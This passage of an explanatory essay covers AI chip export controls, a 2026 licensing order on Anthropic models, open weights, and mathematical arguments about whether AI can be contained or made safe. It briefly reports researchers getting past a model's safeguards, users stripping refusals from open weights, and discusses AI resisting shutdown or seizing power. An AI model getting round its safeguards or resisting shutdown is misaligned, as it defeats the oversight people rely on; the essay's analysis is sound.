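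"Significant" means more than 12 million on a scale called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would train the example model in about seven and a half months. Training a model that required 10^26 operations, a level American officials have used to identify the most powerful systems, would take the same chips more than ten years. The rule therefore restricts attempts to build frontier models much more than it restricts modest projects.

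To limit smuggling, it also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Many American-owned customers there are exempt. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS, an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for the 17-day training run if one company had them all. Buchanan believes DeepSeek bought some of its chips legally and got others from smugglers.

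Stricter chip controls might stop working sooner. Klein suggested to Buchanan that cutting China off from the central technology of the age had made it a more intense competitor. A country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them, and if it succeeds, supply will no longer be concentrated enough for the controls to work. Buchanan accepted that China might see the controls as hostile but did not regret them, because he thought they had preserved the American lead. They may both be right, since the controls could preserve that lead for years while encouraging China to develop the chip industry that eventually makes them ineffective.

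### Eighteen days in June

A government can also try to control the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic responded by taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone.

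The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that officials probably relied on a 2018 law that lets them tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing WMD. But the reported worry was hacking. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to look for software flaws. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

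On 30 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became widely available again. Mythos 5 returned only for a small group of government-approved American organisations, ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports. At the administration's request, OpenAI had just limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers.

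The order took effect almost at once because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. No nuclear inspector has ever been able to disable a technology worldwide within a day. But the order cut off hospitals and software companies along with any spies, and it didn't stop anyone from studying the mathematics.

### Weights that anyone can download

An order of this kind would have been nearly useless against a model whose weights were already public. Some companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, have published weights for anyone to download. Buchanan values this because it lets outsiders study and improve the models, but he also says users can easily remove built-in safeguards, such as a refusal to help with biological weapons.

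Running a model takes far less compute than training one. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the example model would need 2 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens, or several long books' worth of text. That is one thirty-millionth of the compute used to train it. The weights would take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and a handful of advanced chips could run the model. Thieves who copied a company's unpublished weights could also run the model without having to train it, and Buchanan thinks the AI companies are vulnerable to hacking.

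Export law offers little protection here. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a general control on the weights of the most powerful models, but exempted weights that developers had published. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the rule of November 2026 formally abolished it while tightening controls on chips. The US government could still send another private order to an American company, but it has no authority over what a Chinese company publishes.

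The scarcity of chips therefore limits who can build the strongest new models far more than who can use existing ones. A state that wants to lead in AI faces this limit with every new generation of models. A group that wants help with a weapon only needs a model good enough for that purpose, so chip controls can delay it only until someone publishes or steals such a model. The group would still have to obtain the weapon's materials and learn the practical skills.

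## Does mathematics limit how dangerous AI can become?

A shortage of chips can restrict who trains the strongest models, but it doesn't limit what a finished model could do. Some people argue that mathematics does. A theorem would be better protection than an export control, because nobody could evade it. But it would have to apply to the systems people worry about and rule out serious harm, not just perfect performance.

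### The claim that AI is "just math"

"Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips," Marc Andreessen wrote in March 2024, as Hays (2024) reports in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*. That is an objection to regulation, but his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* applies the same idea to safety. It argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no urge to survive or compete because it did not evolve.

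Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied at a conference that November. "Isn't your brain just math?" he asked, since neurons also add up signals. By the same reasoning, he said, nobody should be afraid of Hitler. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, make the argument more carefully in *Aren't AIs "just math"?*. The article is on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI is a physical machine whose workings mathematics describes, much as chemistry describes a brain. They add that simple parts can make up something that seems very different from them, as when ones and zeros encode a picture of a flower, or when humans, who are "mere chemistry", landed on the Moon.

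These replies show that being mathematical does not make AI harmless, since a nuclear chain reaction also follows a short equation. The replies do not settle whether AI systems have anything like an urge to survive, which depends on what training produces. Andreessen is right that evolution did not shape AI systems, but the usual argument that an AI would resist being shut down does not depend on evolution.

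The claim is partly right, because a calculation has no effect until a machine carries it out and someone or something acts on the result, and people can intervene at either point.

### Why no test can certify every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses mathematics to argue that nobody could reliably keep a superintelligent machine from doing harm. A journal published a revised version in 2021.

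The proof starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and running forever if the prediction is "stops". The procedure would be wrong about that program.

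Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm in four steps:

1. Suppose that a procedure could always tell whether a program would harm people.
2. Take any program T, and build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches its second instruction.
4. The procedure's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every T, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

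Rice's theorem, a more general result, shows that no test can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that this rules out even a general test for whether a machine is superintelligent.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that judges every program correctly. Many individual programs are easy to judge, and engineers already prove that some restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, behave as intended. Regulators could demand a proof of safety and refuse any system without one. They would reject many harmless systems, but they wouldn't need a test that works on every system.

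Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods are useless for a superintelligence, which would have to run any kind of program and take in information as complex as the world itself. This is a serious practical objection, and nobody has a formal definition of harm to people either. But the objection is a claim about difficulty, which the theorem does not prove. Their definition of containment is also demanding, because the controller has to stop the machine when it would do harm and let it run otherwise. An operator could cut the power without predicting anything, but everyone would lose the machine's benefits.

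Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could run a program until it either stopped or repeated a state, which would prove that it never stops. This is hopeless in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

None of this limits the harm an AI could do. Undecidability rules out one kind of safety guarantee, which is a reason for more caution. It might slow down an AI that tried to improve itself without changing its goals, since no general procedure could identify all the safe changes. But it would not stop a system that went ahead despite the risk that its goals would change.

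### Problems that would take too long to solve

Some problems have a solution that no computer could reach in time. If the work doubles with each additional item, 100 items take about 10^30 steps, and a computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need 40,000 years. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026), an essay on an investment firm's website, argues that computational hardness is a more reliable basis for thinking about AI than vague intuitions about intelligence.

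*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest argument of this kind. It describes an engineer who receives examples of situations and of what people did in them, and who has to find a program, no larger than a set size, that behaves like a person. The conditions favour the engineer, who has perfect data and may use any method that anyone ever invents. The program only has to match human behaviour somewhat more often than chance.

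The proof relies on a puzzle that another researcher had already shown to be intractable, meaning that no method can solve large cases in a realistic time. The puzzle is to work out, from a source of examples, whether some small program predicts them perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If a fast way to learn human behaviour existed, one could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. It would score above chance if a small program could predict the examples, and not otherwise. This would solve the puzzle quickly, so no such learning method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of the human mind.

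Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. The proof shows that no method can learn every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns as scrambled as a secret code. But human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, or to recognise objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, which computers learned to do more than a decade ago.

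The objection is convincing, although Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. Even if the proof were repaired, it would have little bearing on danger, because a machine does not have to resemble a person to do harm. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed for perfect chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. Programs nevertheless beat every human on the ordinary board, often with moves that no person would choose.

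Many hardness results also depend on conjectures. The proof by van Rooij and her co-authors shows that learning human behaviour is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two less famous conjectures. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the other concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For a problem of size n, the textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps respectively, and after decades of failed attempts many researchers assumed that nobody could lower these exponents. The paper lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.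 Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

The exponents changed so little that the practical effect is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, even if each step takes no longer than before. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. The paper gives no faster method for the general problem of satisfying a set of logical conditions, so a stronger and better-known conjecture about that problem has not been refuted. The episode shows the risk of treating a conjecture as a safety barrier, but it did not make hard problems easy. It also illustrates how little human likeness matters, since a supposed decoy found what experts had missed.

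*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a superhuman AI cannot violate the laws of computational complexity, so problems that really are hard to compute are hard for AI too. If a cipher is as strong as cryptographers believe, even a superhuman AI could not break it on an ordinary computer. But it might steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over. And to win a conflict, it would only have to do better than opponents who face the same hard problems.

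### Errors that no model can avoid

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. If models can never stop making mistakes, perhaps they can never carry out a dangerous plan.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that mistakes are unavoidable in a certain sense. They list every model and every question, and then define the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong. A small example with three models shows how:

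| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer, by definition | no | yes | no |

The correct answers reverse the bold diagonal entries, so model A fails on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, and a variation makes every model fail on infinitely many questions.

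But the proof uses correct answers constructed so that the models get them wrong, and real questions need not be like that. A model could also make infinitely many errors that hardly anyone would notice, for example if it failed only on questions longer than a million words. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small. Their theorem assumes almost nothing about language, so the amount of data it requires could be enormous.

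Kalai and colleagues have a more practical result. They compare producing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, and show that, apart from some small corrections,

share of false statements produced ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged

A model cannot judge facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, unless it has seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

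This applies to base models, which have been trained only to imitate text. A system can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and they propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine, a model with probability p of being right would score p − 9(1 − p) on average by answering. "I don't know" would score zero, so answering would be better only if p were above 90%.

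The definition of an error also matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework behind the earliest version of this result defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it said something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it was true. Because the theorem counts new discoveries as errors, it cannot show that AI is unable to make them.

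Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each piece of text it produces, so it cannot correctly perform a task that needs more, or check another model's answer to it. One small model used about 109 billion operations on any 17-token input, however hard the question was. One of the paper's examples of such a task is finding the shortest route through 20 cities, where comparing every route would mean examining about 10^17 of them.

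The premise is correct for a single step, but a model can take many steps, write down intermediate results, and write a program for an ordinary computer to run. People overcome the limits of mental arithmetic in much the same way. Sikka and Sikka doubt that longer reasoning is enough, because models stop long before they have done the necessary work, but they acknowledge that several models together can do more than one. Checking an answer is also often much easier than finding it. For example, factoring a large number can be very hard, but multiplying the factors to check them is easy. Sikka and Sikka give the standard method for finding all the shortest routes in a network as another example of a task beyond language models. An AI model has since helped to find a method with a lower exponent, and Claude verified the paper's main results with Lean, software that mechanically checks every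 step of a proof.

### How errors add up over a long task

Even rare errors could ruin a long plan. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake is fatal, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 = 0.37, or 37%

Over 1,000 steps, the chance falls to about one in 23,000. This seems a strong reason to doubt that AI could carry out complicated projects alone.

The calculation assumes that nobody checks the work. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of errors, and the system repeats any step that fails the check. The error rate falls from 1% to about 0.1% a step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. If the check catches 99% of errors, the chance is 99%. Checking only the final result can also be enough. A system with a 37% chance of success has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

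Measurements of AI agents fit the version with checking much better. METR calculates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

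If each minute of a 27-hour task counts as one step, there are 1,620 steps. A system that got each step right 99% of the time and never checked its work would finish about once in 12 million attempts. To finish half the time, it would need to get each step right 99.96% of the time. Today's agents must therefore make far fewer than one task-ending error per hundred steps, because they err less often, repair their mistakes, or both.

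Many practical jobs need better than even odds of success, as foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, and reliability is still a weakness of AI. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%. If fatal errors came at a steady rate, the 80% horizon would be almost five hours. The model failed some fairly short tasks while completing many long ones, so task length is only a rough guide to whether an AI will succeed.

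Checking works best where the answer comes quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily verify answers and developers can use the results in training. A plan to seize power cannot be checked this way, because nobody can rehearse it in full. An AI's errors are therefore a better defence against a plan that has to work the first time than against an attacker who can keep trying. Errors can also cause harm themselves, for example if a system wrongly reported a missile attack.

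### What calculation cannot replace

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. Before long the new run looked nothing like the old one. In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny errors grow exponentially, and this limits how far ahead anyone can forecast:

useful time = time for the error to double × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

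If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a hundredfold, the forecast is useful for about 13 days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would add only about 20 days. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, so the gain could be even smaller, and greater intelligence would not remove this limit.

However, a planner that can watch events and adjust does not need a long forecast. Pilots land safely in gusts that nobody could have predicted. Averages can also be predictable when details are not, so scientists can estimate the cooling after a nuclear war without knowing the weather on any particular day.

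Chaos makes weapons that drift or spread harder to control. A change in the wind sent Aum Shinrikyo's sarin towards the wrong building in Matsumoto, and nobody could predict exactly how far a contagious disease would spread. This unpredictability may deter a government that wants a controlled effect, but it is less likely to deter a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. It also makes an outbreak harder to contain.

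The need for physical experiments is a more important limit. If two explanations fit all existing measurements, reasoning alone cannot show which is right. An experiment with two possible outcomes can at best halve the number of remaining explanations, so identifying the right one among 1,000 takes about ten experiments, even if the researcher chooses them perfectly. A poor researcher who tested the explanations one at a time might need hundreds. AI could therefore avoid many experiments, but it would still need some, and it could not make cells grow much faster.

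Suppose a project takes ten years, four for thinking and six for physical work. Instant thinking would shorten it to six years. If better-chosen experiments also halved the physical work, the project would take three years. The slowest physical stage would then limit how fast the project could go.

The need for experiments, unlike the other limits, slows weapons work. The Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, for example, needed three years of experiments even though it had detailed instructions. Experiments are also harder to hide than calculations. After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, it came to rely on computer simulations to maintain its weapons. Its scientists could compare the simulations with records of more than 1,000 earlier tests, which a new nuclear state would not have.

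The delay is shorter where other people have already done the experiments. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, can predict in minutes the shape of a protein that a laboratory might have taken months or years to work out. It learned to do this from more than 100,000 shapes that scientists had measured. Robots could run many experiments at once, and an attacker who did not need a reliable weapon could skip some of them. The need for experiments also slows the development of vaccines and treatments.

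This limit offers the least protection against cyberattacks, because an attacker can copy the target's software, test an attack on the copy, and learn within seconds whether it worked.
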